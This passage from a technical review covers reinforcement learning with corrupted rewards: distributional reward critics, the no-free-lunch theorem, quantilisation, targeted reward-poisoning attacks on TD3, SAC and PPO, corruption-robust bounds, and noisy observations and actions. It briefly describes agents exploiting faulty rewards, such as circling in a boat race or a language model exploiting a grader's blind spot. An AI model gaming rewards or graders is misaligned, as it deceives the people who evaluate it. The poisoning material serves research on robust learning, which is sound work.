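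Two features of these experiments favour the distributional critics. First, the noise moves rewards by whole intervals, unlike noise from real sensors. The correction also moves them by whole intervals, so a correct prediction leaves no error. Second, Chen and colleagues refined the method on the same tasks they report. In the 2024 version, the general critic won or tied in only 33 of the 48 settings. They then changed the loss and the way the critic estimates the reward range, and HalfCheetah had the most room for improvement. A test on new tasks could give a lower figure than 44.

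### Gaussian and uniform noise

Chen and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise and two kinds of random replacement, none of which fit their model. Averaging over noise levels gives 12 comparisons. The general critic won or tied in 10 and reward estimation in 7. Plain PPO also won or tied in 7 by the same 5% rule, although reward estimation is meant for this kind of noise.

With Gaussian noise, plain PPO won or tied in all four tasks, so any correction seems hardly worth the effort. The critic's advantage comes mostly when rewards are replaced with values from the full reward range. With 40% of rewards replaced, the critic scored 2,627 in HalfCheetah, compared with 2,219 for reward estimation, and −8.7 in Reacher, compared with −55.8.

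(The summary gives the general critic 2,332 in HalfCheetah for replacements between −1 and 1, but the detailed scores average 2,784. With the second figure, it wins or ties in 11 of the 12.)

Gaussian noise is harder to correct because the correction formula moves a reading into the right interval but keeps its position within the interval, which is partly random under Gaussian noise. If the noise is wide compared with the intervals, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about $0.29\,\ell$. Random replacement leaves the unreplaced rewards exactly right, so the critic has many more accurate rewards to learn from.

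### Where the most common reading is wrong

An ordinary fault can break the assumption that noise preserves the mode. Romoff and colleagues simulated an inattentive teacher by setting 60% of rewards to 0. The best policy didn't change, and plain PPO still scored 1,613 in HalfCheetah. But 0 became the most common reading for every transition, so a distributional critic would move all rewards into the interval that contains 0 and erase most of the differences between good and bad actions. Chen and colleagues didn't test this kind of noise.

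Reward estimation did little harm here, but it clearly helped only at dropout rates of 90% and above. It made no difference on average at 60% dropout and lowered scores by 5% at 70%. Romoff and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble learning from data in which most rewards are 0.

Rewards that are random by design cause the same problem. On a slot machine that rarely pays out, a distributional critic would treat every win as a sensor error, although the correct value is the average with those wins included. As with the voting step, the readings alone can't show whether an unusual reward is an error or real, so whoever chooses between the two kinds of critic has to know this beforehand.

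Both kinds also need inputs that determine the reward. The penalty for effort in Reacher, for example, depends on the action. When Romoff and colleagues gave their critic only the state, PPO scored −99.9 on Reacher with clean rewards, compared with −7.1 when the critic received the whole transition. The inputs must also be correct, since a critic that receives a wrong joint angle assigns the observed reward to the wrong transition. Neither group tested a critic with faulty states.

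### Rewards that depend on the past, and later methods

Sometimes even the whole transition doesn't determine the reward. In a standard grid-world task, a robot earns a reward of 1 for entering an office only if it has visited the coffee machine first. A critic given only the last step would receive a reward of 1 for some office entries and 0 for others, and would treat the rarer outcome as noise.

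Reward machines handle tasks in which the reward depends on past events. A reward machine is a diagram of a task's stages, such as "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. Once the agent knows its current stage, the reward no longer depends on the rest of the past. Earlier methods for learning these machines needed noise-free rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025, first published in 2022) let the machine produce random rewards and use a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that fits the agent's experience. They prove that the agent reaches an optimal policy in the limit, and their method beat existing ones in two case studies. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) had introduced a similar model for inherently random rewards in *Learning Probabilistic Reward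 Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) deals with errors in detecting events, such as a camera missing the coffee machine. The agent keeps a probability for each stage of the task and learns with PPO. It did about as well as agents with handmade reward machines and better than PPO with a memory network. Because the errors are in the event detector, the study doesn't test how well the method copes with noisy reward values.

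No independent group seems to have replicated the results of the distributional critics. Some newer work makes the value estimates more robust instead of correcting the rewards. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for robot tasks. It adds noise with an average of +1 to every reward and reports that SAC gets worse in HalfCheetah and Ant, while its own method has smoother value errors. On average, this noise is a constant bonus, which can't change the best policy in HalfCheetah, so SAC's decline there must come from how it learns. *VRPO* (2025) takes a similar approach with language models, training the value model to filter out some of the noise.

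Another option is to train the reward model on some trustworthy experience. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) pretrains its agents in safe versions of several grid worlds before moving them to the full versions, which contain spurious rewards. In one of these, a button pays +5 whenever the agent presses it, although pressing it works against the real goal. Because the observed reward is the same every time, its average and its most common value are both wrong, and the agent can detect the error only from its earlier experience.

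## What if the reward errors are systematic or chosen by an opponent?

Most of the experiments so far spread noise over the whole task. When an error affects only one state, the agent's behaviour determines how often the error occurs. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, a goal tile gives 0.9, and most other tiles give 0.1. An agent that visited all tiles equally often would receive a false reward on 4% of its steps. Q-learning ended up on the faulty tile more than 90% of the time. Its observed reward averaged 0.92 per step, while its true reward averaged 0.009.

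An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. Every reading on the faulty tile is 1, so repeated visits only make the wrong estimate more certain, and neither kind of reward critic would help. Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If a good state reads 0, the agent avoids it and misses its true reward.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues ask how well an agent can do if it knows nothing about the errors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the channel $C_s$ in each state can turn any true reward into any observed one. They measure regret as the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the task and its errors. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

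The proof pairs each task with a mirror image:

$$r^-(s) = 1 - r(s), \qquad C_s^-(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The observed reward in the mirror task is $C_s^-(1-r(s)) = C_s(r(s))$, the same as in the original, so the agent can't distinguish the two tasks and behaves identically in both. If it earns a true return of $G$ over $t$ steps in one, it earns $t - G$ in the other.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can earn in the original task. The agent's regret is $M - G$ in the original task and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$ in the mirror. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more.

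Suppose the house robot reads a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. In one possible world, the shower sensor is wrong and the true rewards are 0 and 0.8. In a second, the kitchen sensor is wrong and the true rewards are 1 and 0.2. Over 100 steps, staying in the kitchen has a regret of 0 in the first world and 80 in the second, while staying in the shower has a regret of 80 in the first and 0 in the second. Splitting the time evenly has a regret of 40 in both, which is the lowest the robot can guarantee.

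### Does random noise escape the theorem?

Wang and colleagues write that their method doesn't contradict the theorem because they consider a random noise channel. If the agent knows the confusion matrix, there is no contradiction, but the reason is that knowledge, not the randomness. Everitt and colleagues exclude cases where the exact relation between observed and true rewards is known, since an uncorrupted reward can then be defined.

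The mirror argument also applies to random channels if the matrix is unknown. With two reward levels, it produces the same ambiguity as in CartPole, where error rates of 30% and 70% fit the same readings. The mirror channel has error rates $1-e_-$ and $1-e_+$, so requiring $e_+ + e_- < 1$ rules out one channel in each pair. This assumption makes learning possible. The voting step needs slightly more, namely deterministic rewards and mode-preserving noise.

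The reply also depends on the same matrix applying in every state. On the faulty grid, the readings on the 25 tiles never vary, so the voting step would estimate an error rate of zero and correct nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that their model can cover an adversary who reverses sensor values, but this is true only if the reversals occur at a fixed rate, regardless of where the agent is or what it has learned.

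### Trusted states and outside evidence

An agent can do badly even if it knows that faults are rare. Everitt and colleagues construct tasks in which at most two states are faulty, good rewards are common, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. An agent that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward explores, then settles on some state $s^*$. But the same readings are consistent with a world with only two faulty states, where $s^*$ has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest reading has the highest. With 100 states that could be faulty, the agent's regret can be 0.99 per step, and an agent that maximises observed reward does no better.

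In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so if that state distorts the reward, the agent has no other evidence to check it against. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can overcome this problem if it can also learn about a state from other states. If at most $q$ states distort what the agent observes while it is in them, it can learn every true reward as long as each state can be assessed from a trusted state or from more than $2q$ states. With two faulty states, five viewpoints are enough because the three sound ones form a majority. For example, the house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

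Occasional careful human evaluations can meet this condition if they take place somewhere safe, such as the lab where the robot was built. Stories that describe good and bad behaviour could also meet it, since the agent can hear them in many places. Watching an expert act is less reliable, because the expert's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

The result assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives an assessment. If the person in the kitchen wrongly believes that robots should shower, the robot will hear the same wrong answer in every room, and a majority vote will produce that answer too. The same applies to a grader that consistently misses the same kind of mistake, which a language model can learn to exploit.

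### Quantilisation

An agent without outside evidence can still limit the damage by not seeking the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent explores, lists the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there.

Suppose $q$ of the $|\mathcal S|$ states are faulty and at least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|$ states reach the threshold. The agent then picks a sound state with probability of at least $1 - q/((1-\delta)|\mathcal S|)$, and earns at least $\delta$ per step there. The best threshold under these assumptions is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, and the regret per step is at most

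$$1 - \Big(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\Big)^2$$

This is about 0.06 if one state in 1,000 is faulty and 0.36 if one in 25 is.

Everitt and colleagues compared quantilisation with two forms of Q-learning on the grid, using 100 runs of a million steps. Softmax Q-learning picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. The table shows average true reward per step. The last column shows what an agent would earn by choosing evenly between the goal tiles and the faulty tile.

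| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.8$ | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser does about as well as expected and far better than Q-learning. With one goal tile it does much worse than it should at the two higher thresholds. All three thresholds select the same two tiles, so the scores should be similar, and it is unclear why they aren't. (The bound of 0.36 doesn't apply here, because most of the grid's tiles have low rewards.)

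The averages also obscure the fact that each run either succeeds or fails completely. With two goal tiles, about a third of the runs presumably settled permanently on the faulty tile. Quantilisation makes a good outcome more likely, but the agent never learns which tile is faulty.

Choosing actions at random doesn't give the same protection. If one action leads to a sound state and 99 lead to a faulty one, an agent that acts randomly will nearly always reach the faulty state. A quantiliser chooses between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the sound one.

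Quantilisation loses little observed reward when many good policies score nearly as well as the corrupt one. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a quantiliser could give up about 20% of its observed reward and choose among many ways of winning. But for tasks where the agent can't stay in one state, the published algorithm has to estimate the value of every stationary policy. Everitt and colleagues call this algorithm unsuitable for practical use, and none of the PPO, DQN or DDPG experiments discussed here includes a version of it.

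### Errors that an opponent places

A broken sensor produces errors in the same place whatever the agent does, but an opponent can put errors where they will do the most harm. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much that choice matters. They tested two variants of DQN (dueling, and dueling combined with double) on four small tasks, and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on four simulated robots. The attacker knew neither the learning algorithm nor the task's dynamics, and could change only a small share of the rewards, either at random steps or at steps chosen by one of two methods.

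The table shows scores in Hopper, averaged over ten runs. Without corruption, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 3,502.

| Share of rewards changed | SAC, random | SAC, chosen (method 1 / 2) | TD3, random | TD3, chosen (method 1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 / 3,397 | 3,580 | 3,443 / 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 / 3,489 | 3,524 | 2,845 / 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 / 2,224 | 3,482 | 159 / 963 |
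| 2% | 3,492 | 55 / 2,901 | 3,021 | 23 / 1,501 |

TD3 lost almost none of its score when 1% of rewards were changed at random, but 95% when the first method changed the same share at chosen steps. These scores are for the best policy at any point in training, so the final policies may have been worse.

The corruption is modest by the usual measures. Each change in Hopper was 25 points, so changing 1% of rewards at random adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 per step. Chen and colleagues gave PPO Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 in the same task and saw no harm. A test with random noise therefore can't show that an algorithm is safe from an opponent whose changes have a similar standard deviation.

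Random corruption was sometimes harmful. In HalfCheetah, changing 1% of rewards at random lowered DDPG's score from 9,341 to 6,622 and TD3's from 9,610 to 7,694. A constant shift in the average reward can't change the best policy there, so the loss must come from slower or less stable learning.

The published figures for PPO come from a separate test on Swimmer, a swimming robot, which limited the size of the changes in each batch rather than the share of steps changed. PPO's average return over training fell from 30.1 to 14.8, and to −2.2 when the attacker had access to a good policy for the task beforehand. The attacks also worked on the DQN variants in most tasks, but largely failed against dueling DQN in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. These results aren't enough to rank the algorithms. TD3 was more fragile than SAC in Hopper, but that is one task, and at 1% SAC's scores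 varied by more than 1,100 points between runs.

Xu and colleagues trace the weakness to exploration. An efficient agent rarely retries actions it has learned to avoid. If a few false rewards teach it to avoid a good action, it then collects few correct rewards that could change its estimate, so the attack can have a lasting effect.

### Guarantees under a corruption budget

Theorists limit the opponent with a budget and ask how regret grows with it. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, let an opponent corrupt $B$ episodes, without telling the learner what $B$ is or which episodes they are. For a small task with $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, they prove that regret over $T$ steps is at most about

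$$(B+1)\Big(\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T} + |\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,(B+|\mathcal S|)\Big)$$

times logarithmic factors and a power of the episode length. If $B$ stays fixed, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as training continues. Their algorithm runs several learners in parallel with different tolerances for corruption. The tolerant ones learn more slowly but can correct the mistakes of the faster ones.

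Because the budget $B$ multiplies the main term, nine corrupted episodes make the bound at least ten times larger. The bound becomes meaningless once $B$ reaches about $\sqrt T$. With a million short episodes, ignoring constants, this happens at around a thousand corrupted episodes, or 0.1%.

Later work replaced the product with a sum in simpler settings. In a linear bandit, a task with a single state, the expected reward is a linear function of $d$ features of the action. If $B$ is now the total size of the changes, the best possible regret is of order $d\sqrt T + dB$. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers an opponent that sees each action and its clean reward before deciding whether to interfere, and again obtains a corruption term of order $dB$. Such an opponent can concentrate its changes on actions that the learner rarely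 takes. If the learner takes an action 1% of the time and weights its rewards by 100 to compensate, one unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 100. Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in deep networks.

PPO is a policy optimisation method, and *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound for one such method on small tasks. Apart from a lower-order term, the bound has the form $U + \sqrt{UB}$, so quadrupling the budget $B$ only doubles the second term. But $U$ contains the fourth power of the number of states, which is about 41 million for the 80 groups that Wang and colleagues used in CartPole. The regret presumably also counts corrupted rewards. An opponent could make roughly the first $B$ rounds uninformative, so the loss of true reward can't in general grow more slowly than $B$.

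*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) notes that the best upper bounds in the corruption literature can still grow linearly with the length of training. A linear bound allows the agent to keep losing a constant amount per step, however long it trains.

### When a fixed share of the data is corrupt

The attacks on Hopper changed a fixed share of the rewards, so their total size grew with the length of training. Corruption on this scale leaves an error that more data can't remove. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, prove that if an opponent can corrupt a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes, then for any algorithm there is a task where, at least a quarter of the time, it fails to get within

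$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best policy's value. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and average rewards between 0 and 1, this is 0.5 on a scale that goes up to 100.

What known algorithms guarantee is much weaker. Natural policy gradient, a forerunner of PPO, has an error that grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the false rewards also lie between 0 and 1. For small tasks the bound is of order

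$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^5}}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how well the starting states cover the ones the best policy visits, and 1 is a good value. With two actions, $\kappa = 1$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, this comes to about 14,000, which is far above the maximum possible loss of 100. Ignoring constants, the bound says something useful only if fewer than one episode in two million is corrupt.

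When false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the learner needs a filter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' filtered policy gradient removes outlying data before each update, and its error grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. They built a neural version on TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), PPO's direct predecessor, and tested it on six simulated robot tasks with three seeds. The attack reversed the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. Plain TRPO failed in every task, and in HalfCheetah it learned to run backwards under a stronger version of the attack. The filtered version scored about as well as it did without an attack. In Humanoid, plain TRPO also withstood the attack when the multiplier was 4 or less, so it failed because of the size of the false rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues left open whether PPO and SAC could use a similar filter.

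Xu and colleagues argue that this attack is too weak to test robustness well. In their trials at a 1% budget, reversing the rewards hurt TD3 and SAC about as little as random corruption did. But they reversed the rewards without enlarging them, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues had already found that TRPO can withstand reversal alone. The criticism therefore doesn't show that the original attack was weak. The filter could still fail against subtler corruption, since it removed a smaller share of the false data when the attack was milder. Xu and colleagues' attacks would be a better test of it.

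Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, give a Q-learning algorithm whose accuracy is close to the best achievable when an opponent can replace each reward with any number, with probability $\varepsilon$. The algorithm keeps the past rewards for each state and action, estimates their mean with a method that limits the influence of extreme values, and rejects implausible estimates. After $T$ steps, its error in the Q-function is of order $1/\sqrt T + \sqrt\varepsilon$, and Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term.

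A small example suggests where the square root comes from. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. A real payout of 10 that occurs 1% of the time adds 0.1 to the average, which is $\sqrt{0.01}$. An opponent who controls 1% of the rewards can imitate that payout exactly, so the observed rewards can't determine whether it should count.

This guarantee doesn't cover the attacks on Hopper, because the opponent in Maity and Mitra's model chooses the false values but not the steps where they appear. Each state-action pair therefore has about the same share of false readings. An opponent who could choose which 1% of steps to corrupt could falsify every reading for an action that the agent takes 1% of the time, and no robust average could then recover that action's true reward.

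### Tasks that resist poisoning

Some tasks are hard to poison even when the learner has no defence. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and an attacker who wants the agent to adopt a target policy. The attack requires little tampering if the attacker can make the target policy look best without changing the rewards it earns, because the attacker then rarely has to intervene once the agent has switched to that policy.

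Sometimes the features prevent an attacker from making an action look best without falsifying that action's own reward. Suppose a learner models reward as proportional to effort, and action A takes twice the effort of action B. If B's true reward is 0.5, the learner will infer a reward of 1 for A. To make B look better than A, the attacker has to make the learner estimate that effort lowers reward, which means falsifying B's reward every time B is chosen. The total falsification then grows in proportion to the length of training.

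Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues reduced the question to an optimisation problem and tested its predictions on learned linear versions of HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, with 100 versions for each prediction. When the theory predicted that a task was vulnerable, the agent adopted the target policy in 100%, 98% and 97% of versions, respectively. When it predicted that a task was robust, the attack failed in 91%, 88% and 93%.

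Some versions of the same task were robust and others were not, so robustness is a property of the learned features and may not carry over to the original task. It is also specific to one target policy, whereas an attacker who only wants the agent to do badly can choose from many. "Robust" here means that a successful attack must change the rewards by a total amount proportional to the length of training. Changing 1% of rewards by a fixed amount meets that requirement, so even a robust task could be vulnerable to it.

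The experiments that support the theory used a linear learner, and none of these guarantees covers DQN, DDPG or PPO with ordinary neural networks. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* instead trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to infer good actions from poisoned data while a population of attackers learns to lower the transformer's true reward. The transformer clearly outperformed standard and corruption-robust algorithms on bandit tasks with a learned attacker, and the benefit extended to adaptive attackers and to tasks with several states. This evidence is experimental, and an attack unlike those in training could still succeed.

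## Does robustness to reward noise carry over to noisy observations, actions or dynamics?

A trained policy still takes in observations and outputs actions at every step, but it no longer uses rewards. Reward noise therefore harms performance through what the agent learns, whereas a faulty joint sensor or motor in a robot immediately harms even a perfectly trained policy. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classifies robust methods by whether the disturbance affects observations, dynamics, actions or rewards, because this determines which mathematical model and kind of optimisation suit the problem.

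### The same fault in three places

Suppose a light shows red or green at random at each step. The correct press is left on red and right on green. A correct press earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A fault flips one signal with probability $\omega$: the reward the agent receives, the colour it sees, or the press it sends. The table gives the true reward per step for an agent with enough data to learn the policy that earns the most observed reward. The first figure in each cell is for $\omega = 0.3$ and the second for $\omega = 0.7$.

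| Faulty signal | Fault only after training | Fault only during training | Fault throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Colour | 0.7 / 0.3 | 1 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Press | 0.7 / 0.3 | 1 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

At $\omega = 0.3$, reward flips don't reduce performance in the long run, because they average out. Flipped colours or presses make the agent wrong 30% of the time for as long as the fault lasts, and more training doesn't help. At 0.7, an agent that trains with a faulty colour sensor learns to do the opposite of what the observed colour indicates, which is right 70% of the time but always wrong if someone then repairs the sensor.

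Action noise and observation noise give the same scores here, but they are different problems. If the channel turns the chosen action $a$ into $\tilde a$ with probability $D(\tilde a \mid s, a)$, the agent in effect faces new transition probabilities:

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} D(\tilde a \mid s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)$$

Action noise replaces the transition probabilities $P$, but the result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that trains with the noise can learn the best policy for it. A change in the dynamics, such as a heavier leg, also replaces $P$. Observation noise hides the state, so the convergence proofs for Q-learning no longer apply.

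### Why reward corrections don't repair observations

The surrogate rewards computed from $C^{-1}$ work because each reward enters the learning target as one term in a sum, so only its average matters. A policy, however, acts on individual readings. Suppose a robot is at position 0 or 1 and its sensor reports the wrong one 30% of the time. Applying the same correction to the readings turns a 1 into 1.75 and a 0 into −0.75. The corrected readings average to the true position, but the robot is never at either value, and a network that has only seen positions 0 and 1 could respond to them unpredictably.

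Known error rates can also help an agent combine several noisy observations. If both positions are equally likely beforehand, a single reading is right 70% of the time, and the majority of three independent readings is right 78% of the time, provided the robot hasn't moved between them. Parac and colleagues use a related method, in which the agent keeps a probability for each stage of a task. But combining readings requires some memory of past ones, and the usual versions of PPO and DDPG for robot tasks act only on the current reading.

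A reward critic doesn't help the policy with a wrong observation either, since it changes only the reward. It may even make things worse, because it predicts the reward from the same faulty readings. Suppose the true reward is a robot's forward speed $v$, which is normally distributed with mean $\bar v$ and standard deviation 1, and the speed sensor adds independent normal noise of the same size. The best prediction of the reward is then

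$$\mathbb E[r \mid \tilde v] = \bar v + \tfrac12(\tilde v - \bar v)$$

so a reading 2 above the average gives a predicted reward only 1 above it. The prediction also depends on $\bar v$, the robot's usual speed. The same reading therefore implies a different true speed once the policy improves, and data from older policies, which help a critic with correct inputs, become misleading.

A critic that predicts the most common reward can also treat correct rewards as errors when observations are noisy. Suppose a robot earns 1 at its goal and 0 everywhere else, and the reward sensor works perfectly, but only 60% of the readings that place the robot at the goal are correct. The other 40% come with a reward of 0, which the critic would change to 1. The agent would then learn that it only needs to appear to be at the goal.

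### Disturbing finished policies

In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) trained PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC without noise on five simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker). They then disturbed the trained policies' observations or actions and recorded the percentage change in score, using six seeds and 100 episodes per seed.

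Their simpler disturbances, which require no knowledge of the network, add or subtract an amount limited to a share of the value or of its possible range. Disturbances with the opposite sign to the value generally did the most harm. An opposing disturbance of 50% of an action's value halves the force, and one of 200% reverses it. Up to a limit of about 50%, disturbing observations did at least as much damage as disturbing actions. In HalfCheetah, most of the damage from disturbing observations had occurred by a limit of 10%. Beyond 50%, that damage levelled off, while the damage from disturbing actions kept growing up to 200%.

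TD3 and SAC held up best under these disturbances, followed by PPO and then DDPG. Liu and colleagues suggest that paired critics and randomness in training help TD3 and SAC, but didn't test this.

The order changed when the disturbances used the network's own gradients. One method shifts every observed number slightly in the direction that most increases the policy's loss $L$:

$$\tilde s = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s L)$$

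A second attack repeats this in 25 steps, and a third changes the action instead, using the value function or the action probabilities to estimate what would lower the reward. DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive to changes in observations, although most algorithms did about equally badly. SAC lost a large part of its score from even small changes to its actions, which Liu and colleagues found surprising. This is possibly because the attack relies on the agent's own estimates, so it may be stronger against an algorithm whose estimates are accurate. In that case, the test partly measures the accuracy of those estimates.

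Ant, a four-legged robot, had an outsized effect on these results. Without it, TRPO replaces DDPG as the most vulnerable algorithm under simple disturbances. Opposing Ant's actions raised the score of most algorithms, which suggests that their policies were far from optimal. Small gradient-based changes to TD3's actions improved its average result by almost 100%, but only when Ant was included. That gain may explain why TD3 ranks first overall for robustness even under gradient-based attacks, although the paper also lists it among the algorithms most sensitive to false observations.

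The study leaves out DQN because all five tasks have continuous actions. Liu and colleagues cite 2017 work by Huang and colleagues, who tested DQN, TRPO and A3C (an earlier policy-gradient method) and found DQN particularly susceptible to manipulated observations.

### PPO, DDPG and SAC on the same tasks

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) compare PPO with DDPG more directly in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ordinary versions of PPO, DDPG and SAC for a million steps as baselines for their method, then tested the policies under three kinds of noise. The first replaces a share of the actions with random ones. The second adds Gaussian noise to every observed number. The third rescales each physical parameter of the simulator by a random factor at the start of an episode. The table shows average scores over five seeds at noise levels from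 0.1 to 0.3. The level is the share of random actions, the standard deviation of the observation noise, or the largest relative change in a parameter.

| Task and channel | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, actions | 1,168 → 633 | 5,917 → 2,735 | 6,498 → 2,826 |
| HalfCheetah, observations | 1,280 → 566 | 2,598 → −17 | 1,949 → 113 |
| HalfCheetah, dynamics | 1,468 → 856 | 7,509 → 4,724 | 8,130 → 4,615 |
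| Walker2d, actions | 1,048 → 453 | 483 → 121 | 3,241 → 639 |
| Walker2d, observations | 732 → 334 | 319 → 141 | 2,600 → 208 |
| Walker2d, dynamics | 1,625 → 915 | 792 → 441 | 4,130 → 2,219 |

In HalfCheetah, DDPG scores more than four times as much as PPO under action and dynamics noise, but falls behind it under stronger observation noise. Results vary so much across seeds that this reversal is clear only at a noise level of 0.4, where PPO averages 338 and DDPG −278. In Walker2d, DDPG scores lower than PPO in every condition. Which of the two algorithms does better therefore depends on both the task and where the noise enters.

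SAC loses 92% or more of its score between the two levels of observation noise, while PPO loses a little over half. SAC did well in the simple tests of Liu and colleagues, but those scaled the disturbance to each reading or its range. Here, every observed number gets noise of the same size, which can swamp a joint angle and barely affect a fast-changing velocity. PPO may also lose less because its gait is slower, and a slow gait can probably survive misreadings that would trip a fast one.

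These losses follow a different pattern from those under reward noise. When 30% of rewards were moved to another interval, PPO lost 31% of its clean score in HalfCheetah but only 11% in Walker2d. Under observation noise, it lost about the same share in both tasks, and under action noise it lost more in Walker2d. The comparison is only suggestive because the implementations differ, but PPO's tolerance of noisy rewards in a task doesn't seem to carry over to noisy observations or actions.

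The method that Satheesh and colleagues propose does show some transfer between channels. It trains the agent on pessimistic values, as if bad next states were more likely than they are in the simulator, and increases the pessimism as the agent improves. The pessimism concerns only the dynamics, yet the method also raised PPO's score in HalfCheetah under the strongest observation noise from 175 to 546. Some of that gain may simply reflect better policies, because its scores were also much higher under mild noise. It offers no comparable protection against false rewards. Its target is

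$$r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p} \mathbb E_{s' \sim p}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $p$ ranges over transition probabilities close to the simulator's. The reward enters unchanged, so a wrong reward has its full effect.

### When the noise occurs

Gu and colleagues divide disturbances in their benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, among three "disruptors". The observation disruptor changes the state or the reward that the agent receives, the action disruptor changes what the agent does, and the environment disruptor changes the dynamics or the reward function itself. Grouping observed states with observed rewards makes sense for building software, since both are signals from the environment, but it hides the fact that a finished policy uses the states and not the rewards.

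The benchmark also distinguishes "in-training" noise, which is present during both training and testing, from "post-training" noise, which is present only during testing. In HalfCheetah, PPO and SAC got worse as the standard deviation of noise in the states or actions increased from 0.1 to 0.15, and the decline was steepest when the agents had trained without noise. In Ant, PPO also did worse when disturbances were larger or more frequent. In another Ant test, false states chosen by a language model reduced PPO's performance more than states drawn at random from the same range.

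If a "post-training attack" on rewards means adding noise to the rewards of a finished policy, it can't change the robot's behaviour, only the reported score. Zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would move the total over 1,000 steps by about 5 points, in a task where scores run into the thousands. Gu and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of how a trained policy withstands changes to the reward after training but, according to the caption to their results, they trained PPO with noisy rewards and then tested it without noise. That is a sensible test of what PPO learned, and it matches the middle column of the red and green example. It isn't comparable with their post-training tests on states and actions, which disturb a policy that was trained without noise.

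In some systems, reward noise still matters after training. An agent that keeps learning while in use depends on its rewards, and so does a network that takes past rewards as input, such as the transformer that infers good actions from poisoned data. People may also use observed returns to choose among trained policies, and a biased reward could lead them to pick the wrong one even though it doesn't change how any policy behaves.

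### Has anyone tested every channel?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the distributional reward critic, ran the broadest recent test in *RobustRLlib*. It covers 17 algorithms designed for robustness and six standard ones, under 273 disturbance settings. The robust algorithms did better on average at every disturbance strength, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's score.

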